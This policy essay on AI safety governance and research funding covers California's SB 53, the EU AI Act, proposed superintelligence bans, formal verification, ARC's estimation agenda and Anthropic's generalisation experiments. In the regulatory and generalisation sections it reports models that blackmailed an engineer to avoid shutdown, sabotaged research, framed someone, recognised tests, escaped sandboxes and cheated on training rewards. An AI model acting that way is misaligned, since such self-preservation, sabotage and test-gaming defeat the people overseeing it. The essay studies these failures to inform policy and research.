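An accident can also trigger a review. The National Transportation Safety Board is an example of planned adaptation because it keeps investigators ready before anyone knows what will fail. It has issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them. AI regulators need both kinds of review because some problems build up gradually and others appear suddenly.

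The EPA's reviews have not ended arguments about the evidence. The Cato Institute's *Rethinking Air Quality Regulation* argues that the EPA's benefit estimates overlook uncertainties and regional differences, and that the agency should weigh costs explicitly. Regular reviews can consider only what the law allows, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these standards.

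### California's experiment

California's SB 53 is the closest American equivalent for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 put into law.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explain the reasoning. Policymakers who act too early could entrench bad rules, but waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use the resulting evidence to write better laws. The State of California's SB 53 (2025) sets this schedule:

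| What | Who reports | How often | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developer | Review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Risk assessments for a new or substantially changed model | Large developer | By the time of release | The public, in summary |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
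| Serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and governor, as anonymous totals |
| Whistleblowers' reports | Attorney General | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and governor, as anonymous totals |
| Definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer | Department of Technology | Yearly, starting by 1 January 2027 | Legislature |

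So far, California's law relies mostly on trusting developers. It gives officials no right to test a model or inspect a company's records. The Attorney General can sue, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Developers also write their own frameworks and can be fined for breaking them, so they have a reason to keep their promises vague. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

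The yearly review is also too narrow. It covers the three definitions in the last row of the table but leaves out the definition of a serious incident, even though the break-in at Hugging Face fell below that threshold. The first state report on incidents could therefore be nearly empty, and legislators might mistake that for good news. The Department of Technology could review the incident definition along with the others, and again after any major event that nobody had to report. An independent scientific panel could publish its own assessment first, as in the EPA's process. Every two or three years, the state auditor could examine whether the law has reduced harm.

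One little-noticed clause could improve the evidence sooner. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A company could then choose to follow the federal standard, but it would violate state law if it failed to meet that standard. If October's federal guidance on agents qualified, its broader definitions would become binding on any company that chose this route. But few companies would choose it unless the state offered something in return.

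### Who can inspect a model, and who can stop one

California's legislators left out powers that the European Union (EU) has.

| | Can officials test a model? | Can they stop a release? | How can the rules change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The law gives them no right to | No | The Department of Technology recommends, and the Legislature decides |
| EU, AI Act | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, and they can order a withdrawal or recall | The Commission can amend the computing threshold; most other changes need legislation |
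| White House accord | It relies on auditors whom the companies hire | It creates no legal power to | By agreement with the companies |
| UK | Only if the company cooperates | No | No frontier AI law exists to revise |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the EU's powers escalate. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and finally require changes or restrict sales. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a company's own commitments legally binding, which would prevent the company from quietly withdrawing voluntary promises like those in the previous section.

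The EU's code of practice sits between the law and those commitments. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The Commission says it will place more trust in signatories and send more information requests to companies that haven't signed, such as Meta. This gives companies a reason to sign, but it could also mean that officials look least closely at companies that are good at paperwork.

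Officials intend to use their stronger powers sparingly. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it could open formal proceedings in December or January. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still dispute whether the act covers testing, because it exempts research.

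Europe has also already revised its rules for high-risk AI systems, though before anyone had seen how they worked in practice. A package of amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The original proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards were ready, which is a sensible reason to wait.

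Singer and colleagues describe the coming New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. Legislators won't learn much about which approach works best from three similar laws, but the states could share a reporting form and pool their counts, which would be useful because each state may receive only a handful of reports a year.

The White House accord, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, has nearer deadlines. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had promised safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. This matters little if the contracts allow for the new standards, but otherwise a company could use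 the gap to define a narrow audit. Auditors also have no legal power to make a company fix a serious problem they find.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gives the most complete public list of missing powers. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, including powers to get access to models, independent checks of safety claims, controls on internal use and training, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee praises the AI Security Institute (AISI) but notes that it isn't a regulator, so if its tests and a company's tests disagree, nothing obliges the company to act. The committee's recommendations include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and more flexible regulation.

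AISI's reliance on cooperation from companies is also a reason for caution about giving it regulatory powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. Companies might share less with testers who could use the results against them. But voluntary access is least dependable when a test goes badly. Parliament could give a separate regulator the power to demand access and leave the testing to AISI, which would also keep the body that studies models separate from the one that makes decisions about them. The committee notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, so a British ban on releasing a model might only keep it out of Britain.

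### What standing oversight costs

Standing oversight needs expert staff, access to models, a secure budget and the authority to say no. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If each cost €150,000 a year, the annual payroll would be €24 million. Computing would add to that, but even a total several times larger would be small beside the possible fines, which could exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

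Finding the people is harder than paying for them. Christoph describes the EU unit as small and the supply of independent evaluators as "thinner still". Governments could offer specialist pay scales and share evaluators with one another. They should also pay for secure computers on which officials can run a developer's unreleased model. Without these, officials with a legal right to access a model may be limited to sitting in the company's offices and running the tests its staff suggest.

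A multi-year budget would help keep the work going when political attention fades. Regulators could charge the largest developers a fee, as the US drug regulator does with drug companies. A fee makes the regulator partly dependent on the companies, so legislators should set the amount and companies should have no say in how officials spend it. Fines should go to the general treasury, since a regulator that keeps its fines has an incentive to look for the violations that bring in the most money.

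Officials need a procedure for stopping a release as well as the legal power to do it. They have to know who can issue the order, what evidence is enough, how quickly the company can appeal, and whether the model stays off the market during the appeal. A temporary order of, for example, 30 days would let them act on an ambiguous test result without first having to prove a violation. It would do little good after a developer had published the model's weights, so the committee lists irreversible release as a separate gap.

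### How revisable rules fail

The clearest sign that reviews are being skipped is a deadline that passes with no report and no consequence. California's first review deadline is 1 January 2027. A review with no data from the previous year is almost as bad. Lawmakers could let outsiders sue over a missed review, which is how several EPA reviews got started. They could also have the stricter of two proposed thresholds apply until officials finish a review. If the rule simply expired instead, its opponents would have a reason to delay the review.

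**Capture by industry.** McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a stable rule to a good one, while public-interest groups fear losing if they have to fight the same battle repeatedly. That fear is reasonable because every scheduled review gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule. One sign of capture is that revisions keep weakening a rule against the advice of independent assessors. Weakening alone proves little, since some EPA reviews loosened standards because the evidence supported it.

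Another sign is people who hold public and company roles at the same time. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the UK's AI minister, the MP Chi Onwurah objected that the chair of ARIA, the public research funder, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay as chair. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Moves between jobs are harder to judge. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the California office that receives incident reports. Because there are so few experts, a total ban on such moves would leave regulators short of staff, but waiting periods and public registers of interests have few drawbacks.

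Rules can change more slowly than the technology they govern. In Narayan (2026), *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, task length would grow about fivefold between yearly reviews, about 28-fold in two years, and about 4,000-fold over the five years between EPA reviews, though we shouldn't expect the trend to hold that long.

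California's procedure adds a further delay. If the Department of Technology recommended a new definition in January 2027 and legislators passed it that autumn, it would take effect in January 2028, when the evidence behind it was a year old. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definitions, but the final law leaves this to the Legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Elected legislators should decide the law's purpose, but they don't need to vote on every technical threshold. They could let an agency adjust thresholds within fixed limits after giving companies a few months' notice.

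A rule has probably fallen behind when models it doesn't cover perform as well as the ones it regulates. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If several models trained with less computing did as well on tests of dangerous abilities, the threshold would no longer separate frontier models from the rest. Officials could check this every six months using public test results.

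A regulator may hold its reviews on time and still learn nothing if it reads only summaries that companies wrote. A warning sign is that nobody in government can name a finding that would change the rule. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* suggests that agencies sometimes design rules to be easy to test and adjust. An AI regulator could require new monitoring at half of a company's internal test sites for three months, then compare how many planted failures each half caught. If the monitoring worked, all the sites would get it, and the company would have little reason to object to a short trial.

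### No further development until safety is shown

All of these repairs assume that a society can survive its mistakes long enough to revise the rule. Someone who thinks a superintelligent system could cause an irrecoverable failure has good reason to reject that assumption. A strict solution view, such as MIRI's, implies a rule that stops development until researchers can show that it is safe.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

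The best argument for such a ban is that it puts the burden of proof on developers. Under SB 53, a developer can carry on until officials notice a danger and persuade legislators to act. A ban also doesn't depend on tests that models may recognise as tests, or on a regulator keeping pace with a technology that changes every few months. It would bind all American companies at once, which answers part of Anthropic's argument against pausing alone.

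Drug regulation supports part of this argument. American companies must complete clinical trials before they sell a new drug, but the trials involve relatively few, fairly healthy people, and the wider population can react differently. McCray and colleagues describe the traditional system for catching those reactions after approval as weak, partly because busy doctors had little incentive to report them. So a rule requiring proof first still needs monitoring afterwards. Drug companies can begin with a small trial, whereas MIRI doubts that any small trial could show how an AI system would behave once it was able to take over.

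Critics of the bill have strong objections too. Reason argued in its headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI, because a list of precursor traits can easily describe products already on sale. A narrow list might miss the dangerous system. An American ban would not bind developers elsewhere, and the UK committee expects cheap Chinese open-weight models to spread quickly. A long halt would also delay medical and scientific benefits and leave researchers without stronger models to study. That last objection matters less to someone who thinks researchers shouldn't build stronger models yet.

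The hardest problem is deciding when to lift the ban. MIRI's condition for lifting it is a scientific consensus, but a law would have to specify who judges whether one exists and on what evidence. If legislators leave that vague, a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, or end as soon as a new majority finds it inconvenient.

A ban can be revised, though. McCray and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a treaty with provisions for adapting to new information. Governments phased those chemicals out, reassessed the science at least every four years and tightened the schedule. They could also identify the chemicals precisely and find substitutes for most uses, both of which are much harder with superintelligence.

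The narrower ban on recursive self-improvement looks like the better starting point for drafting. Singer and colleagues, who support SB 53's more gradual approach, also say California will have to address recursive self-improvement. Companies already use their models in research, so a law would have to specify which steps need a human decision, such as starting a large training run or changing the rules for monitoring a model. Inspectors could check those steps in a company's records. Legislators could require a new assessment every six months from scientists with no role in licensing. They could allow a company to automate a step only after those scientists had published what evidence would satisfy them.

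## Funding theory and formal guarantees

If scientists were asked what evidence a company should have before automating its own AI research, incident reports and test results would be of limited help because they describe existing systems. Theory can produce results that cover any system meeting certain assumptions, including systems nobody has built. The management view tends to leave out theoretical work because it gives managers nothing to act on this year.

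Paul Christiano makes the most concrete case for funding alignment theory now. He led alignment research at OpenAI, and in 2026 he returned to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that today's methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Monitoring and safeguards would then give people time, probably months or years, to find other methods. He expects people to spend most of that time dealing with immediate threats, so some of the thinking about other methods has to happen beforehand.

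His estimate also gives a reason to spend more on capable organisations. In the remaining 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, but companies might still lose control by applying them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. Funders should treat theory as insurance against one kind of failure and weigh it against other uses of the money on that basis.

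### A guarantee, step by step

The best-known proposal for formal guarantees is guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a world model (a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification (the property the system must have) and a verifier. The verifier checks the system against the specification within the world model and produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

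Suppose an AI controller fills a town's water tank through a pipe with two valves, one behind the other. Closing either valve stops the water.

1. **World model:** In any hour, each valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sticking open, independently of the other. A full tank overflows if both stick in the same hour.
2. **Safety specification:** The chance of an overflow in a year must be no more than 1 in 10,000.
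3. **Verifier:** It proves that the controller orders both valves shut for every possible sensor reading that indicates a full tank.
4. **Quantitative bound:** The chance of both valves sticking in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. A year has 8,760 hours, so even if the tank were full all year, the chance of an overflow would be at most 8,760 in 100 million, or about 1 in 11,400. The controller passes.

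Now suppose that both valves share a power supply, which fails in one hour out of 100,000 and leaves both stuck open. The chance of both sticking in a given hour is then at least 1 in 100,000. If the tank is full all year, the chance of an overflow is about 8.4%, roughly 960 times the bound. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the valves fail independently.

Checking the model's predictions might not reveal the error. If each valve still sticks in one hour out of 10,000 overall, its maintenance record will match the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe.

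Dalrymple and colleagues let the verifier use several world models, weighted by how likely each is. The guarantee then accounts for uncertainty about which model is right, but it is often much weaker. If the engineers thought there was just a 1% chance that the power supply was shared, the bound would rise to roughly 1 in 1,100 and the controller would fail verification. A guarantee of one in a million therefore means little unless people are almost that sure of the model behind it.

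The specification can also be wrong. A controller that never opens the valves satisfies this one perfectly and leaves the town without water.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents keep refining a world model as they work, measure the gap between the model and reality, and correct for it. That would help with gradual changes, but less with the power supply, because the first clear sign of the error could be the overflow.

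### What no verifier can do in general

A verifier can check a simple controller, but large neural networks are much harder to check. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input. For any one combination of on and off units, the rest of the check is simple arithmetic, but 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

Großmann cites a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For one simplified type of transformer, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For systems general enough to run any program, non-trivial properties are undecidable, so no procedure always gives the right answer.

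These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular network is too hard to verify. If only 20 of the 300 units can switch over the inputs that matter, the verifier has about a million cases to check, which is easy. A hard limit on an agent's memory and number of steps makes its behaviour decidable, although checking it might still take far too long.

Engineers can also build systems that come with their own evidence. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes neural certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For a controller, the certificate might be a quantity that must fall at every step, which shows that the system will stabilize. An AI system can search for the certificate and a small, trusted program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI.

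*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists another approach, which is to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify it. It suggests this will work for only some abilities. A physicist can write down a method for steering a rocket, but not the method she uses to recognise her mother's face. Many of the abilities that make frontier models useful are probably more like recognising a face.

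### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest public programme on guarantees, Safeguarded AI at the British research funder ARIA, has changed its aims considerably. In 2024 it set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that first verifies its proposals.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a funding stage for a dedicated team to develop AI for this workflow. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he would probably have funded nobody, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities soon.

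Nora Ammann, who succeeded him, published a revised plan in May 2026. The £18 million for the cancelled stage went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and is instead funding eight cybersecurity projects for £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

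The new focus has good precedent. In an earlier US defence programme, formally verified software, including software on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly as the software got larger, and AI could change that.

ARIA's programme is now mostly about proving properties of software that AI writes, and much less about AI systems themselves. Verified containment would be valuable after a year in which agents kept escaping from tests. It still belongs under formal guarantees in the two-view table, but its benefit is closer to the resilience that Großmann wants. A funder interested in guarantees about a frontier model's own behaviour should not assume that the programme covers them.

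### ARC's search for explanations

ARC seeks reliable estimates rather than proof. Its paper *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸, so a developer would need to test about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one. A developer who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. This estimate is reliable only if the developer is right that the conditions are independent.

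ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds, roughly, that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computing. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. The main idea is that the algorithm may never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test could pass a million random checks, but a mechanistic algorithm could not infer from them that the next input was safe. The explanation is meant for the algorithm, and people may never understand it.

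The latest result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), gives a method for estimating the average output of simple, untrained networks with random weights. The method calculates the distribution of activity in each layer from the one before, by tracking averages, spreads and more complex correlations, instead of running sampled inputs through the network. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict accuracy target, this method needs less computing than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width.

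In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10–100 with four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code is slower than the counts suggest.

The results on rare events matter most for safety. The method estimated the probability of events as rare as 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 random tests. That many random tests would usually produce no such event.

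ARC's method lacks good guarantees for trained networks and for deep ones, and frontier models are both. ARC ran a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd in which the first phase used 32-layer networks, and the best entries mostly used variations of sampling. Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack. In a June 2026 overview, one of ARC's researchers wrote that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of this structure, and called continued failure to do so "a huge red flag". ARC's earlier experiments on language models were more encouraging. In *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probabilities of rare outputs.

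ARC plans to record structure as training adds it to the network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a finished network's workings were hidden in the same way, inspecting it afterwards would be hopeless, but a record of its training might still reveal them.

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that anyone can find the explanations. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argued that the search would need a way to divide a limited budget among explanations of different parts of a model's behaviour, which "seems extremely hard". A later reply is that the plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to need this. That answers his objection, but only an explanation of a trained network would show that the new plan works.

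Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the programme that would flag unusual failures, is the least developed. ARC hopes a system that knows why a model normally succeeds could notice when it succeeds for the wrong reason, for example when an agent gets the right answer by stealing the answer key. The overview describes the method as "mostly on the back burner", and its writer can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

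Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical at under 50%. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. Christiano runs the programme, so a funder should discount these guesses. He also thinks there is a significant chance that, if ARC's approach fails, ARC will find out within 6–12 months, which would be unusually quick for theory.

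### What a developer would get

| | What the developer gets | What it depends on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with no failures | An upper limit on the failure rate | Tests that resemble real use, and a model that behaves the same in both | The model recognises the tests |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A bound that covers every input in the world model | The world model and the specification | A cause of failure is missing from the model |
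| ARC's method, if it worked | An estimate of how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it do so | An explanation of the trained network, a description of its inputs and a definition of catastrophe | The explanation misses something important |

ARC's method could in principle estimate a failure rate as low as one in a billion without running billions of tests or observing a failure. The developer could then train the model to lower that rate. Ordinary training can't reliably reduce such rare failures, because a failure that never occurs in training has no effect on the model.

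The developer would still have to define a catastrophe precisely enough for an algorithm to score, which ARC's researcher considers the most neglected part of the agenda. The computing could also be expensive, because ARC would let the search for an explanation use as much computing as training did. That would double the bill, which ARC calls "a small price to pay". A company whose competitors skip this step may be unwilling to pay it, so even a complete theory might go unused unless a law required it.

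### Cheaper proofs

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) describes prominent people taking this as bad news for safety because they expect similar leaps in AI research soon. Snider agrees that progress will be fast, but thinks it lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before AI could act broadly in the real world.

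AI's mathematical ability helps alignment theory only if it also works on alignment's own problems. The clearest case so far comes from Resolution, an alignment research organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that one of its researchers worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan for translating a major known theorem, the resolution of singularities, into Lean. The agents then carried out the plan in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines at an estimated computing cost of $135,000. The theorem is part of the mathematics behind one theory of how training shapes what a network learns, and Resolution has already used the result to extend that theory.

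This shows that AI has made it much easier to check and build on known mathematics, but not that AI can work out what an alignment theorem should say. Another experiment suggests that AI's success depends on having a way to score ideas. Anthropic had AI agents develop fixes for ten known alignment failures, and the best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Every failure came with a benchmark, so the agents could keep trying ideas and see which ones scored better, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't have a precise definition yet.

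People also still have to understand the results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that mathematicians are racing to simplify proofs written by AI. A correct proof that nobody understands is still a proof in pure mathematics, but in alignment somebody has to judge whether its assumptions match the model a company is about to release. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, people will need to audit the specifications and assumptions most carefully.

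Theory budgets should therefore cover computing as well as salaries. Resolution's week cost more than half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average theory grant in 2025. Routine proofs will probably get cheaper, so funders could reasonably postpone them, and ARIA cancelled its funding stage for the same reason. It makes less sense to postpone stating problems precisely, because companies have little commercial reason to do it and AI can't work on a problem nobody has stated. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano hopes AI systems will eventually find the solution themselves. They would make faster progress with a good list of problems.

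### Paying for slow work

Long grants let a theorist spend a year on an idea that might fail. They can also keep a failed programme going, because theorists can always describe a lack of results as groundwork. A three-year grant could begin with a short statement of what would count as failure and when the researchers would know. For example, ARC could name a small trained network that its method should explain within a year. If the method failed, the funder would help the researchers move to other problems without penalising them for admitting the failure.

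Funders that change their plans can waste applicants' work. ARIA freed £18 million for its proof tools by cancelling its funding stage, but applicants had presumably spent weeks on their proposals. Funders that want to keep the option to change plans could pay shortlisted teams for the time they spend applying.

Precisely stated problems let outsiders contribute without first learning a research agenda. Before the matching sampling principle, ARC had no benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough. Now it can ask one academic to extend its results to transformers and another to work on a problem from physics. But researchers may solve the version of a problem they can state precisely and neglect the one that matters. ARC's best results are for random networks, while companies release trained ones. A funder should ask how solving each problem makes the next, more realistic one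 easier, and reserve some money for people trying to turn a vague idea like anomaly detection into a precise conjecture.

**Prizes** pay only for results and can attract people grantmakers haven't heard of. ARC's contest offered $50,000 in its first phase and $100,000 in its second. ARC encouraged contestants to use AI and warned them that the tool for counting computation was easy to cheat. After the first phase, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced that the networks would be half as deep and four times as wide, partly to make ARC's preferred type of method more competitive. It also announced a ban on any computation the tool couldn't count.

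Closing the loophole was right. Changing the networks is reasonable for a sponsor that wants to develop a particular method, but success in the second phase would then be weaker evidence that the method beats sampling in general. Sponsors can reduce this problem by keeping a second leaderboard for the original task. ARC also planned a separate prize for the best idea described in a technical report, which rewards an insight that doesn't win on score. Prizes still favour people who can afford to work unpaid, so they should supplement grants.

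**Outside review** is a check on funders who like a theory because they know the theorist. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA reviews applications to its current call for projects in quarterly batches and reserves the right to fund none of them. This removes the pressure to spend a budget on weak proposals. But few people can judge alignment theory, many of them know each other, and a panel that has to agree will tend to reject unusual ideas. A funder could let each reviewer fund one project even if the others dislike it.

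A single panel is also poorly placed to judge every important aspect of a theory. A mathematician or a proof checker can establish whether a result is correct. An engineer from a company that trains frontier models can say whether its assumptions hold for any real system and whether the result would change what the company does. The engineer's employer may benefit from a particular answer, so the funder should ask engineers from at least two companies.

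## Funding research on how models work and generalise

Most theorists start with assumptions and ask which systems meet them, while empirical researchers take a trained model, try to find out why it behaves as it does, and use the answer to predict what it will do in untested situations.

Some researchers study generalisation, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. A student who has memorised past exam papers can get the same marks on them as one who understands the subject, and the difference appears only when the questions change. These researchers change how a model is trained, then test it in situations the training didn't cover.

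Other researchers work on interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings, including the long lists of numbers, called activations, that it produces as it processes text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), divides the most ambitious version of this work into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. The last step is the easiest to skip, because a plausible description looks like a finding even before anyone checks it.

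Carlsmith's version of solving alignment depends on this research. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he proposes that developers first get an AI to follow instructions where it has no real chance of going rogue, and make sure it isn't faking. They then study how its behaviour generalises across safe situations until they have good reason to expect it to keep following instructions in dangerous ones, where the instructions must rule out going rogue. Developers need to understand generalisation because they can't rehearse the dangerous situations. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that people have "only very crude tools to control how models generalize".

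### Training Claude to give advice

The most useful recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained this behaviour out of Claude.

They first looked for the cause and concluded that Anthropic's training probably hadn't rewarded blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had picked up from internet text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

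They then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). The sizes are in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

| Extra training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
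| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats in which a user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of an AI refusing to do almost exactly what the tests tempted it to do had surprisingly little effect. Adding reasons to the examples helped far more. Training on chats in which the AI only gave advice to a user facing a dilemma worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth of the data, although these chats looked nothing like the tests.

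Training on the advice chats also generalised more widely, and the resulting model did best on overall misbehaviour in a broad automated audit. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

This effect depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, training on chats about the same subject left the misbehaviour rate at 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

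Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none written to resemble the tests. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training was itself meant to make the model less harmful, so the result doesn't show, and the researchers don't claim, that the benefits would survive training that accidentally rewards cheating. OpenAI found that some of the training behind its Hugging Face agents had rewarded cheating in this way, so the experiment most worth funding next is a test of whether the benefits survive such training.

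The study is strong evidence that the choice of training data affects how far good behaviour spreads, but weaker evidence about today's best models. Most of the experiments used models that are now more than a year old, and the audits cover a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why documents work better than chats, which makes it harder for them to predict what the same methods will do elsewhere.

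### A less optimistic update

Seven months later, another team at the same company gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both accounts fit the view that good generalisation is possible but hard to predict. Lindsey describes what often happens across Anthropic's training, while Kutasov and colleagues describe the best methods they found. They also found that the obvious kind of training generalised poorly, and they reached the better kind by trying many datasets. Hubinger made a related distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

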